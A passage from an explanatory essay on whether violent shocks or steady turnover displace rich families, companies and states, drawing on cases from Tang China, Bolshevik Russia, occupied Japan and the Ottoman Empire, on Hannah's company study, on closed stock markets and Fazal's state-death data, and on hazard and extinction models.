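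The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A father's rank helped his sons throughout the dynasty, so a family could stay in office for generations without any benefit from its ancient name. About a quarter of the later epitaphs were for men from prominent branches, a slightly larger share than among the earlier ones. The aristocrats had probably lost their special advantage by the eighth century, but many of them were still rich in 880. Huang Chao's rebellion could have destroyed most of those who remained, even if most of the great families that fell during the dynasty fell for other reasons.

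### Russia after 1917

The Russian nobility was also in decline before the revolution. By 1914 nobles owned about half as much land as they had kept when the tsar freed the serfs in 1861. They had sold much of the rest to peasants and merchants, and some had invested the money in shares, bonds and city property.

Russian peasants began seizing estates in 1917, months before the Bolsheviks came to power, and on 8 November the new government abolished private landownership without compensation. Village communes divided the fields among households, often according to the number of people each had to feed. The government nationalised the banks in December, cancelled the state's debts early in 1918 and took over large-scale industry that June. Within eight months of the Bolsheviks taking power, rich Russians had lost the legal right to almost every kind of property that made people rich. Landowners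 could sensibly have moved money into shares or government bonds to guard against falling grain prices, but this gave no protection against expropriation.

The civil war that followed delayed enforcement. The Nobel family, who owned one of the largest oil companies in Baku, lost their wells when the Red Army took the city in 1920. A few months later, Standard Oil of New Jersey agreed to buy about half of the company, paying $6.5 million immediately, because it expected the Bolsheviks to fall. The sale saved part of the Nobels' fortune, although the claim they sold turned out to be worthless.

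Between one and two million people left the country. Others stayed and lived much more modestly. Some former landlords farmed a peasant-sized plot on their old estate until the government ordered their eviction in 1925. Engineers and managers often kept working in the nationalised factories as salaried specialists because the new rulers needed their skills.

Unlike William, the Bolsheviks did not create a new class of rich owners. Peasants received the land but lost control of it when Stalin forced them into collective farms from 1929. Officials directed the factories but could not sell them or leave them to their children, and many died in Stalin's purges of the late 1930s. A study of private fortunes would show the old owners disappearing in 1918 and no new ones replacing them, even though control of Russian industry changed hands several more times.

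### Japan under occupation

In Japan the old owners lost control of their companies, but most of the companies survived. When the country surrendered in 1945, four family-owned conglomerates, or zaibatsu (Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda), controlled about a quarter of the capital invested in Japanese companies. The American occupation authorities blamed the zaibatsu for supporting militarism and wanted to break the families' hold on the economy.

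A government commission took over the shares of the holding companies at the top of these groups and of 56 members of ten families. It sold them to the public, giving employees priority. The families received government bonds that they could not sell for ten years, while prices were rising fast. The authorities also barred family members from running their former companies.

A capital levy passed in 1946 reduced other large fortunes. Its rates rose from 25 percent on wealth just above 100,000 yen to 90 percent on wealth above 15 million. The levy left the rich much closer together, though like Germany's flat levy of 1952 it did not change their order. Two owners with 20 million and 40 million yen, for example, would have ended up 2 million apart instead of 20 million, and a little luck in the following years could have reversed their positions.

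Land reform did change the order, because it affected only one kind of property. The government bought all the farmland that absentee landlords rented out, and most of what resident landlords rented out beyond about one hectare, and sold it to the tenants. The share of farmland under tenancy fell from nearly half to about a tenth by 1950. Landlords received fixed prices, mostly in bonds, but wholesale prices rose about sixtyfold between 1945 and 1949. The payment was so small in real terms that the reform counts as expropriation, even though it was legally a purchase.

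The companies fared much better than the families. The authorities named 325 firms for possible break-up but split fewer than twenty, because by 1948 the United States wanted Japan as an economically strong ally in the Cold War. In the 1950s many former Mitsui and Mitsubishi companies formed new groups by holding one another's shares, and professional managers ran them. The Mitsui and Mitsubishi names are still prominent in Japanese business, but the founding families never regained control.

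All of this was done without killing the owners or abolishing private property, but it required a foreign army with no ties to the Japanese rich. Before the war, reformers in Japan had proposed help for tenant farmers, but landlords were strong enough in parliament to block most of it.

### Ottoman confiscation as routine

Some rulers took large fortunes regularly, without a war or a revolution. Until the 1830s, Ottoman sultans seized officials' estates, usually when an official died or fell from favour, a practice called müsadere. Many high officials had entered the sultan's household as boys, taken from Christian families and trained in the palace. The sultan regarded them as his servants, so he regarded the wealth they had gained in office as his own. In the eighteenth century, when the treasury was short of money, sultans increasingly seized the estates of provincial notables and tax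 farmers, who had bought the right to collect taxes.

Confiscation of this kind was an ordinary risk of high office. A vizier could become one of the richest men in the empire but have little prospect of leaving his fortune to his sons. This reduced the reward for saving and gave officials a reason to spend or hide their money.

Heirs could often save an estate from confiscation, however, by negotiating a payment to the treasury. The economic historian Yasin Arslantaş, who has studied confiscations from the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, argues that sultans weighed what they could gain against a family's ability to resist. Officials also put property into religious endowments, which sultans were reluctant to touch, and appointed relatives as paid administrators. A few families stayed powerful for generations, including the Köprülüs, who founded several such endowments and produced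 a series of grand viziers between 1656 and 1710. In 1839 the sultan issued an edict that guaranteed property and the rights of heirs.

Müsadere fits neither side of the debate about violence, because it was expropriation but not a rare catastrophe, and the families it ruined had not lost to better competitors. A historian who counted only wars and revolutions as shocks would classify these losses as peaceful turnover and might then mistake them for evidence of competition. The families that lasted were those that could bargain with the sultan or put their wealth beyond his reach, and they were not necessarily especially good investors.

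### Crises chosen without regard to fame

England, Tang China, Russia and Japan are famous because their upheavals were extreme. To find out what usually happens to elites, researchers need a sample of crises not chosen for their outcomes. The Seshat group, which builds databases of past societies, has tried to provide one. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age, including many little-known ones. The researchers recorded whether each crisis led to particular consequences, such as civil war, conquest, population decline or the downfall of the elite.

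They found that the consequences varied widely and did not correlate with one another. If so, a state's breakup is a poor guide to whether its rich families lost their property. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026), drawing on more than 150 cases, report that the vast majority ended in massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or complete collapse. Few societies escaped with mild consequences.

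Peter Turchin, one of the group's founders, gave figures for about a hundred cases in *End Times* (2023). In nearly two-thirds of the crises, large numbers of the elite sank to the level of commoners. In about one-sixth, somebody tried to exterminate an elite group. Some crises may have had both outcomes, so the share with neither was between about a sixth and a third.

These figures support the view that crises are dangerous for elites, but they do not measure expropriation. An elite family could lose its position because a new regime took its land, or because there were too many heirs and too few government posts. The figures also do not show what share of elite families fell in each crisis, which could range from a substantial minority to nearly all.

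The data are also incomplete. In the first nine cases of Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the coded data behind the project, the researchers marked downward mobility as unknown in six and extermination as unknown in seven. Seven of the nine were societies in the ancient or medieval Americas, which archaeologists know mainly from ruins and pottery. The one case with confirmed downward mobility comes from China, which has written histories. Around the start of the first century, the regent Wang Mang reduced members of the imperial family to commoners and dismissed officials, but the researchers recorded no extermination.

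Any percentage therefore depends on how one treats the unknown cases. Suppose the outcome for elites is known in 60 of 100 crises, and 40 of those 60 involved mass downward mobility. That is 67 percent of the known cases, but the share of all 100 could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

A database of crises also has no peaceful periods in it, so it cannot show whether more families fell during crises or between them.

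Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) uses a list of several hundred states with the dates when each began and ended. Kemp argues that states dominated by a small elite tend to grow fragile because the elite takes more and more from everyone else. A 2023 study he wrote with the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off.

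The end of a state is a poor measure of what happened to its property owners. Scotland ceased to be a separate state in 1707, when its parliament voted for union with England, but Scottish landowners kept their estates. In England after 1066, landowners lost nearly everything even though the kingdom survived with most of its counties and courts. State-mortality data therefore cannot show the share of collapses in which the rich were killed or dispossessed.

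### Why case histories overstate violence

Historians' understandable focus on upheavals can mislead readers about how often wars displace the rich. Suppose that 10 wars out of 100 destroy a ruling class and the other 90 leave it in place. If historians describe what happened to the elite in all 10 of the first group but in only 9 of the others, readers will find that elites fell in 10 cases out of 19, or 53 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

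The Wars of the Roses, fought over the English crown between 1455 and 1487, displaced fewer owners than their reputation suggests. Parliament confiscated the estates of hundreds of people on the losing sides, but according to the historian J. R. Lander, it later reversed almost two-thirds of these confiscations. The historian K. B. McFarlane found that about a quarter of English noble families died out in the male line every twenty-five years in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and that the wars hardly changed this rate. Most of these families ended because no son survived, and their land often passed through a daughter to another noble family.

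Expropriation also leaves better records than gradual decline. Domesday Book exists partly because William wanted to know what his followers had received. Ottoman officials made inventories of the estates they seized, and the Japanese commission listed the shares it took. A family that sells a farm every ten years leaves only scattered deeds, which nobody has a reason to collect. Extreme violence can leave fewer records of some kinds, as the missing epitaphs of the 880s suggest, but chroniclers and poets still described the destruction of Chang'an. The many clans that had vanished from the Chinese elite by the ninth century left no comparable account of how they fell.

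## Large companies, stock markets and states

Gradual decline is easier to trace in companies than in families because listed companies publish accounts and their shares have a price. Companies also matter here because they and governments control most of the world's advanced AI systems. In 1890 the English economist Alfred Marshall compared firms to the trees in a forest, which all grow old eventually. By 1910 he had seen the first giant corporations and was less sure. He wrote that they often stagnated but did not easily die.

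### The largest industrial companies of 1912

In *Marshall's 'trees' and the global 'forest'*, the business historian Leslie Hannah (1997) tested Marshall's two views by taking the world's 100 largest mining and manufacturing companies in 1912 and following them to 1995. Each was worth at least $26 million in 1912, and the largest, US Steel, had 221,025 workers. They had been joint-stock companies for 32 years on average and had already survived the mergers and failures of the years around 1900, so they were fairly sturdy.

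To measure growth, Hannah divided each company's market value in 1995 by its value in 1912, after adjusting for the rise in American share prices. A ratio of 1 means a company kept pace with the stock market. US Steel was worth $8.7 billion in 1995, even after buying a large oil company. It would have been worth $90.5 billion if it had kept pace, so its ratio was about 0.1. For companies that had been sold, Hannah used the purchase price.

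Of the world's 100 largest companies in 1912, 52 were still independent in 1995, 28 were larger than they had been in 1912, and 21 were still among the 100 largest. The average ratio of 1995 size to 1912 size was 1.4, but a few very successful companies, such as Procter & Gamble at 8.1, raised the average. The median was 0.4, and the most common value was zero.

Hannah's *La evolución de las grandes empresas en el siglo XX* (1996), a Spanish version of the study, lists what happened to each company. The table shows how many companies ended, by cause and date.

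| How the company ended | 1912–1945 | 1946–1995 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Nationalisation | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Failure or break-up | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 32 | 49 |

(The total is one more than Hannah's summary implies, so the summary must classify one company differently.)

Takeovers account for about four-fifths of the endings. Revolution clearly destroyed only the three Russian companies, or 6 percent of the total. The other three nationalisations were of French coal companies in 1945. If these count as results of the Second World War, the share rises to 12 percent. Two more cases followed from changes to Germany's borders after the First World War. The Hohenlohe works lay in Upper Silesia, which Germany and Poland divided in 1922, and French buyers acquired a steelworks in Lorraine in 1919, after France recovered the province. Including both brings the share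 to 16 percent, still far below the half that the strong claim requires.

On the broadest count, violence explains 8 of the 17 endings before 1945 and none of the 32 later ones. But companies did not disappear any faster in the earlier period. On these dates, about one vanished every two years up to 1945 and slightly more than that afterwards, although fewer were left. *Die Überlebenschancen der Großen*, a German version (Hannah 1998), gives a different impression because it reports that a quarter of the companies had gone within 33 years. That figure probably includes firms that merged and later separated again, such as the German chemical companies that formed IG Farben in 1925. Even so, it implies a loss of about 0.9 percent of the remaining companies a year before 1945 and 0.7 percent afterwards, a small difference for a period with two world wars and the Depression.

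### German, American and Russian companies

In Hannah's results by country, large German companies did not do much worse than large American ones, even though the German companies went through defeat in two world wars, hyperinflation, the division of the country and break-ups ordered by the Allies. This suggests that war was not the main danger to large companies.

| | United States | Germany | Britain | Other countries |
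|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in 1912 | 54 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| Independent in 1995 (%) | 48 | 57 | 60 | 53 |
| Still in the top 100 (%) | 19 | 29 | 47 | 0 |
| Average size ratio | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

German companies were slightly more likely than American ones to survive as independent firms. There were only 14 German companies, so the difference could easily be chance. Hannah finds no significant differences between the three main countries, except that American firms were slightly more likely to disappear. Takeovers removed more large American companies than the wars removed German ones. Other firms bought 27 of the 28 American companies that ended, 22 of them between 1955 and 1988.

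A company's industry mattered more than its country. The average ratio was 0.1 for textile and leather companies and 0.2 for coal, but 2.4 for chemicals and 3.7 for oil. Bayer, BASF and Hoechst all at least doubled in size relative to the stock market, even though Britain and the United States had seized German patents and the Allies had broken up IG Farben. Results also varied widely within industries. Siemens and AEG, both German electrical companies, went through the same wars, but Siemens ended with a ratio of 3.4, while AEG's had fallen to 0.3 by the time Daimler-Benz bought it in 1985.

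Russia is the exception, as all three of its companies lost their property there after the revolution, however well they had been run. The study contains few such cases because 83 of the 100 companies had their headquarters in the United States, Germany or Britain, none of which abolished private industry nationwide, although East Germany did so after 1945. A sample with more companies from Russia, China and eastern Europe would include many more such cases but fewer of the world's largest firms.

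### Losing a mine, an owner or a company

Hannah calls nationalisation the greatest risk that the giant companies of 1912 faced. It ended only six of them, but governments took over many others without ending them. Every Russian, Mexican and French company on the list spent some time in state ownership, as did many German companies and parts of some British ones. The French glassmaker Saint-Gobain operated much like a private firm while the state owned it, and it was private again by 1995. Hannah therefore counts it as a survivor, although its shareholders had to give up their shares.

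A company can also survive the loss of its main property. Rio Tinto, a British company, ran copper mines in southern Spain. General Franco's government brought the mines back into Spanish hands in 1954, but the parent company used its skills elsewhere and became one of the world's largest mining groups. In 1995 its size relative to the stock market was about 80 percent of what it had been in 1912. American copper companies that never suffered a comparable seizure did worse.

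Some companies that were taken over were later expropriated. Hannah's list records the Mexican oil company El Águila as taken over rather than nationalised because Shell bought it in 1919, but Mexico seized the business in 1938 along with the rest of the foreign oil industry.

Large companies most commonly disappeared through slow decline. Hannah describes how competitors copied the leaders' methods, built rival brands and found new mines and oil fields, until the leaders no longer made unusually high profits. The economist John Kay, in *Never has the cult of gigantism gone so far*, notes that great corporations rarely go bankrupt and are usually bought by a livelier company after a long decline. Distillers, a merger of the main Scotch whisky producers, declined for sixty years before Guinness bought it in 1986.

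In a takeover, owners usually lose control of the company but keep their wealth, because the buyer pays the shareholders, often more than the market price. Russian shareholders in 1918 lost both their control and their wealth. Hannah's list therefore suggests that in countries with secure property, controlling owners mostly lose control by selling their shares.

### Why listed companies disappear

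Hannah's companies were exceptional, and most listed companies disappear much sooner. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) used a financial database of more than 25,000 companies traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

Daepp and colleagues first looked only at companies that had both appeared and vanished within the period. These had a half-life of about 7 years, the age by which half were gone. But this leaves out every company still trading in 2009, including the most durable ones. To include them, the researchers calculated the fraction of companies that survived each year of age and multiplied the fractions together. If 90 percent survive their first year and 95 percent of those survive their second, the chance of reaching age two is 0.90 × 0.95,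 or about 86 percent. A company still trading in 2009 counts towards every age it had reached. This method gives a half-life of 10.5 years, and other methods that include survivors give 10.8 and 11.9.

They also found that the yearly risk of disappearing hardly depended on age. A company that had been listed for forty years was about as likely to vanish in the following year as one listed for ten. With a constant risk λ, the share of companies left after t years is

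S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the half-life is 0.69/λ. A half-life of 10.5 years corresponds to a risk of about 6.6 percent a year.

If companies had large, lasting differences in quality, the weak ones would tend to fail first and older companies would be noticeably safer. Suppose half of all new companies are strong and face a 5 percent risk of disappearing each year, while the other half are weak and face 15 percent. The average risk starts at 10 percent, but after twenty years most of the weak companies have gone and the average among the rest is only about 6 percent. The roughly constant risk observed in practice suggests either that such differences are small or that something offsets them as companies age, such as rigid rules or skills that no longer suit the market. Some selection may still occur. Daepp and colleagues found signs that more companies have extremely long lives than a constant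 risk would predict, and that companies which were larger when they entered the market tended to last longer.

Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1 percent of the disappearances, more than five times the combined share of bankruptcy (4.5 percent) and liquidation (3.5 percent). Another 15.2 percent of the companies lost their listing, and investors took a few private. A further 28 percent are classed as "other". No category covers war or expropriation. Some cases could be among those classed as "other", but there cannot be many in the United States and Canada in those years.

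The 100 giant companies of 1912 lasted far longer than a half-life of ten years would imply. At that rate, fewer than one would have been left after 83 years, but 52 were. Their size is probably part of the reason. The definitions of survival also differ, since Daepp and colleagues count a company as dead when it leaves the stock market, even if it continues under the same owners.

### Stock markets that closed

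Owning shares in a company's competitors can protect its shareholders from its decline, but not from the collapse of a whole country's market. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices for 39 countries, in some cases going back to 1921, to find out how unusual the American record was. After inflation, American share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year between 1921 and 1996, the fastest of any country. The median for the others was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, without counting dividends, an investment would grow to about 23 times its original value at the American rate and to less than twice its original value at the median rate.

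Estimates of what shares normally earn had relied mainly on American data, and this is a case of survivorship bias. An economist who studies only markets that are still open has already left out the ones where investors lost the most. Jorion and Goetzmann measured the bias by building a world index in several ways. The NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of their work, gives the results for 1921 to 1995:

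- 5.35 percent a year when each market counts only from its last interruption onwards
- 4.86 percent when the index bridges temporary closures but drops markets that closed for good
- 4.74 percent when markets that closed for good lose half their value

The first and last figures differ by only 0.6 percentage points, but over 74 years that is the difference between an investment growing 47-fold and growing 31-fold. The gap also understates the danger to any one owner, because a Shanghai family with all its money in the city's exchange could have lost everything when it closed, while an investor with shares all over the world lost a little.

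Estimates of how much investors lost when a market closed are partly guesswork, because there are no prices afterwards. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, report that the published version of Jorion and Goetzmann's study assumed a loss of 75 percent when a market disappeared permanently. They consider this too low, arguing that the loss should be 100 percent for Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 because the new governments abolished shareholders' rights entirely. Shanghai got a stock exchange again in 1990, but people who had owned shares in 1949 received nothing from it.

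Białkowski and Ronn also want to count a total loss in Germany in 1933 and France in 1940, because these regimes could take anyone's property and rights at will. A total loss is less convincing as a measure of what the average shareholder lost. They acknowledge that one economic historian told them only part of the French population lost its rights. A Jewish shareholder might have lost everything while a neighbour kept the same shares until after the war. Neither average returns nor national wealth shares show such individual losses.

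Some exchanges closed without investors losing their property. According to Taylor's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets*, officials in 1914 feared that the outbreak of war would set off a rush to bring money home across borders. The New York exchange closed for about four months, and shareholders still owned their shares when it reopened. Falling prices gave some warning of permanent closures. According to the NBER summary, markets that closed for good had fallen by 27 percent in the year before, compared with 16 percent for those that later recovered. Investors who sold early could save something if they could move the money abroad.

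Stock market records therefore support the claim about violence better than company records do. Few large companies ended because of war or revolution, but a revolution could wipe out every shareholder in a country at once, including those who had chosen their companies well.

### States that lost their independence

States have no shareholders to buy out, and governments that wanted another state's territory have often taken it by force. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 died, and 50 of the deaths (76 percent) were violent, compared with 6 to 16 percent of the endings among Hannah's companies.

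Prussia annexed the kingdom of Hanover after defeating it in 1866, and the Soviet Union absorbed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. An absorbed state can come back, as all three Baltic states did in 1991, but companies absorbed by larger firms re-emerge less often.

Fazal finds that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to die. Both rivals might prefer that the buffer state stay independent, but each has a reason to seize it early because it fears the other will take it first. A country's location has little to do with how well its government manages the economy, so this kind of targeted shock could end even a prosperous, well-run state.

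Violent state death became rare after 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out seven months later. States still ended peacefully, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany in 1990. Fazal attributes much of the decline in violent state death to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons and the falling economic value of territory may also have contributed, but the effects of the three are hard to separate because they all date from about the same time. If the norm is the main cause, whether violent state death stays rare depends on powerful states continuing to uphold it.

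The strong claim thus holds for states over the whole period since 1816, mainly because of what happened before 1945. It fails for large companies in countries where property was secure. Those companies mostly ended in takeovers after years of decline. The claim holds for companies in revolutionary Russia. Force can also remove a company's owners while leaving the company in business, as happened with the family firms of occupied Japan.

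However, state death is a poor guide to how governments lose power. Russia remained a state in 1917 even though revolutionaries overthrew its rulers twice that year. Fazal argues that since 1945, powerful countries have tended to replace foreign governments instead of annexing their territory. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is an example. A count of state deaths leaves out these violent changes of control, as well as the many governments that left office peacefully after losing an election.

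## How rare shocks compare with steady turnover

Whether violence caused most turnover depends on how many rich families drop out of the top group in peaceful decades. In the American censuses, the share that dropped out ranged from about 30 percent in one state to more than 80 percent in another.

### One decade in ten

Exit rates from different decades cannot simply be added together. If 71.4 percent of a group leave in each of two decades, the total is not 142.8 percent, because the second decade's losses come out of the 28.6 percent who remained. Hazards can be added. For a ten-year exit rate e, the cumulative hazard is

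H = −ln(1 − e)

This is the continuous risk of leaving, summed over the decade, that would produce the observed exit rate. An exit rate of 31 percent gives a hazard of 0.37, and a rate of 85 percent gives 1.90. In a century with nine calm decades and one shock decade, the shock's share of the total hazard is

share = H(shock) ÷ [H(shock) + 9 × H(calm)]

With these two rates, the share is 1.90 ÷ (1.90 + 3.34), or 36 percent.

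The table applies the formula to four cases. The first uses the national rates that Kalsi and Ward found for the 1850s and 1860s. The second takes its calm rate from the *Forbes* 400, where about half of the households left each decade, and the third takes its calm rate from Alabama in the 1850s. Both combine that rate with the 85 to 98 percent that southern states lost in the Civil War decade. The calm rate in the last row is hypothetical.

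| Calm exit rate (%) | Shock exit rate (%) | Shock's share of hazard (%) | Shock's share of departures counted once a decade (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4 | 77.4 | 12 | 11 |
| 50 | 85–98 | 23–39 | 16–18 |
| 31 | 85–98 | 36–54 | 23–26 |
| 5 | 85–98 | 80–89 | 65–69 |

The last column compares lists of names from the start and end of each decade, as in the earlier example of the hundred families. It gives lower figures because a list of 100 names can show at most 100 departures, however violent the decade. The hazard also allows for newcomers who take a vacant place and lose it before the decade ends. If a revolution removes everybody, the hazard becomes infinite and the shock's share reaches 100 percent, regardless of peacetime turnover. Comparing lists works better for a case like Russia, where nobody took the old owners' places.

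On either measure, shocks account for a larger share of turnover when fewer of the rich leave in calm decades. A shock that removes 85 percent of the rich accounts for more than half of the century's hazard only if fewer than 19 percent leave in a calm decade. For a shock that removes 98 percent, the limit is 35 percent. By the plain count, the limit is about 10 percent for both shocks.

Some hereditary elites may have come close to that. Thomas Malthus compared lists of Berne's prominent families from 1583 and 1783 and found that three-quarters of the names had disappeared, according to *Extinction*, a London Review of Books review of a book by the palaeontologist David Raup. That is a loss of about 7 percent a decade. McFarlane's figure for English noble families, a quarter every twenty-five years, works out at 11 percent a decade. At these rates, a decade that removed 85 percent of the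 families would account for 75 percent of a century's hazard in Berne and 65 percent in England. By the plain count, it would account for 58 percent of departures in Berne and 46 percent in England.

These figures count only families whose names died out. A family could lose its money long before its last son died, so the true exit rates must have been higher. The figures still suggest that the strong claim about violence is most likely to hold in societies where law and custom protected the rank of old families, and least likely in places like New York in the 1850s.

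### How firm the shares are

False links between census records make shocks look less important than they were, especially where peacetime turnover was lowest. Suppose that 22 percent of links are false, which is within the high range suggested by Kalsi and Ward's data on doctors and lawyers, and that every false link looks like an exit. False links would then add 0.25 to the exit hazard in every decade. Removing this amount leaves the shock's share of the national hazard at 12 percent. In Alabama, however, the exit rate in calm decades falls from 31 to 12 percent, and the shock's share of the hazard rises from 36–54 percent to 60–77 percent.

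A plausible amount of error could therefore reverse the conclusion for the South, though other problems bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Alabama had one of the lowest exit rates in the country in the 1850s, so using it as the peacetime rate for the whole region exaggerates the contrast with the war. The change in the census questions between 1850 and 1860 probably also made Alabama's planters look more secure than they were. The southern figures are also based on a national ranking, in which southerners could lose their places because northerners were getting richer.

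Temporary exits also count as much as permanent ones. Short absences are probably more common in peacetime, when people often drop just below the threshold, than after a confiscation. Kalsi and Ward found that people in the Deep South were less likely than other Americans to enter the top 1 percent in both the 1860s and the 1930s, so there is little sign that ruined families returned in large numbers. Leaving out temporary exits would therefore tend to raise the shock's share of exits.

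The frequency of shocks matters as much as their severity. If turnover in calm decades matches Alabama's rate and each shock removes 85 percent of the richest owners, two shock decades in a century would account for 56 percent of the total hazard, while one in two centuries would account for 21 percent. A single century of American history cannot show which frequency is typical.

The timing of the shock does not affect the hazard, but it greatly affects how many of the families who were rich when the century began are removed by the shock. If 31 percent of the group leaves in each calm decade, only 3.5 percent of those families would remain after nine decades, so a revolution in the tenth could remove at most 3.5 percent of them. The same revolution in the first decade would remove 85 percent. This may partly explain why people remember revolutions as the end of an old elite even where most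 of the elite was fairly new.

### Growth against seizure

The hazard calculation treats all owners alike, but some grow their fortunes faster. In the earlier example, an owner whose fortune grew 2 percentage points a year faster than a rival's was about 2.7 times as rich as the rival after fifty years. If the faster owner also faces a 1 percent risk each year that somebody seizes everything, the chance of losing the fortune within fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent.

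On average, the faster owner still comes out ahead. A 61 percent chance of being 2.7 times as rich as the rival gives an expected fortune about 1.6 times the rival's, and the yearly risk would have to reach about 2 percent to cancel that advantage. But any one owner still has a 39 percent chance of losing everything. The next table shows how the outlook changes with time and with the number of fast-growing owners, if each faces a separate 1 percent yearly risk.

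| Years | Lead of a fast grower who survives | Chance that one fast grower survives (%) | Chance that at least one of five survives (%) | Chance that at least one of twenty survives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times | 90 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 50 | 2.7 times | 61 | 99 | over 99 |
| 100 | 7.4 times | 37 | 90 | over 99 |
| 200 | 55 times | 13 | 51 | 94 |

Over ten years, neither growth nor seizure changes much. Over two centuries, any particular owner whose wealth grows fast will probably lose it, but if there were twenty such owners at the start, at least one has probably kept their fortune and become enormously rich. When many owners have the traits that favour growth, separate seizures can determine which of them become the richest without preventing all of them from doing so. A seizure can eliminate those traits from the richest group if only one or two owners have them.

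This protection disappears if the risks are shared. If a single revolution would take all twenty fortunes, the chance that at least one lasts a century falls from over 99 percent to 37 percent, the same as for one owner. The Bolshevik decrees were a shock of this kind. Ottoman confiscations were closer to separate risks, because the sultan usually seized one official's estate at a time.

The effect of numbers also appears in the history of life. Raup (1981), in *Extinction*, asked whether trilobites, a large group of sea animals that died out about 250 million years ago, could have disappeared through bad luck. In his model, every species has the same chance of splitting into two as of dying out, 9 percent per million years. Over 350 million years, a group that starts with one species has a 97 percent chance of disappearing, and a group that starts with ten has a 73 percent chance. For trilobites,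 with Raup's estimate of roughly 6,000 species, the chance is practically zero. But he calculated that they could have died out if their species lasted just 14 to 28 percent less time than those of other sea animals. Small lasting differences can thus determine whether a large group survives over a very long period, while luck can easily eliminate a small one.

The 1 percent risk is only an illustration, and the real figure is hard to estimate for any country because general seizures are rare. In *Crisis without Collapse*, a theoretical paper on why capitalism has lasted, Ova (2026) counts fifteen crises since 1848 that people said would end capitalism. Capitalism survived them all, but Ova notes that this record is compatible with a chance of collapse as high as 18 percent in each. By the same method, a hundred years without a general seizure are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 3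 percent. At 3 percent a year, an owner would have a 78 percent chance of losing everything within fifty years.

Owners can do much better if they keep some of their wealth where it can't be seized. Suppose a seizure happens once a century on average, and the owner then starts again with whatever is left. An extra 2 percentage points of yearly growth makes up for the seizures in the long run if the owner keeps at least 14 percent of the fortune each time. An owner with one-seventh of the family's wealth abroad could therefore roughly keep pace, over several centuries, with a rival whose fortune grows 2 points a year more slowly but is never seized.

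Owners whose wealth grows fast can also ruin themselves if they bet too much, even when the state takes nothing from them. Pérez Marco (2014), in *On Pareto Theory of Circulation of Elites*, uses this to explain why Pareto's elites keep changing. In his model, owners repeatedly bet a fixed fraction of their wealth, winning an equal amount with probability p and losing the stake otherwise. The fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run is 2p − 1, given by a rule from gambling theory called the Kelly criterion. With a 60 percent chance of winning, this fraction is 20 percent. Owners who repeatedly bet more than about 39 percent are almost certain to be ruined in the long run, even though every bet is favourable.

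If an owner bets half their fortune each time, and each bet raises expected wealth by 10 percent, the average fortune after 100 bets is nearly 14,000 times its original size. But an owner who wins exactly 60 of those bets is left with about 3 percent of the original fortune. The average is so high because of a few extraordinarily lucky owners.

Pérez Marco argues that most people take more risk than they can survive, which would cause turnover among elites even without wars or better competitors. The mathematics is sound, but his evidence about behaviour consists mainly of remarks by a former trader, a poker player and Keynes. Norway's tax records suggest that at least some very rich families avoid ruin for decades. Still, the model helps explain why the people whose wealth is growing fastest at any moment may not be the ones who are rich later, since many of them took enormous risks and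 have not lost yet.

### Which owners a shock removes

The seizures discussed so far struck owners regardless of their traits. Raup's work on extinction describes three ways species can die out, and each has a rough counterpart among owners. Some species die out at random, in what Raup called a field of bullets, much as bombs might hit one factory and miss the next. Others die out because they cope less well with ordinary conditions, like a badly managed firm that fails in a recession. A third group dies out because it lacks a trait that made little difference in normal times but suddenly determines who survives. Similarly, a family's religion may not affect the returns it earns until a government begins to persecute people of that religion.

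In the second case the shock speeds up ordinary selection, and in the third it changes the criteria. Targeted shocks therefore also select among owners, though they may favor those with portable wealth, friends in the new government or a strong army.

Suppose 100 landowners and 100 merchants start equally rich, and the landowners' fortunes grow 2 percentage points a year faster. After a century, a revolution seizes the property of 80 percent of the landowners but only 20 percent of the merchants, who can move their money abroad. That leaves 20 rich landowners and 80 rich merchants, but each remaining landowner is 7.4 times as rich as each remaining merchant, so the landowners as a group still hold nearly twice as much wealth. If the landowners' growth advantage had been only 1 point, the merchants would hold more. Whether faster growth or mobility matters more depends on how far apart the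 shocks are and on whether one counts owners or wealth.

Fossil research supports the idea that catastrophes change which traits matter for survival. In *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023) studied 6,562 genera, or groups of related species, of sea-floor animals from five classes. In normal times, genera that lived across a wide area were much less likely to die out. During the five largest mass extinctions, this protection weakened in all five classes and had no measurable effect in three. Body size became more important for some animals and less important for others. The change is clearer in clams and snails than in the two classes of brachiopods, another kind of shellfish, for which a model with no change fitted best.

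Spreading money across shares and bonds did not protect Russian landowners from the Bolsheviks. Similarly, living across a wide area protects a species from a local drought or disease but may not help when conditions worsen everywhere.

Palaeontologists disagree about how selective mass extinctions are. Raup (1995), in *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, thought that victims and survivors mostly differed little, and that most survivors of an unfamiliar disaster would be "fortuitously preadapted" to it. *Identifying the most surprising victims of mass extinction events*, a study of brachiopods, states that extinctions rarely fit a random model and often depend strongly on where and how the animals lived.

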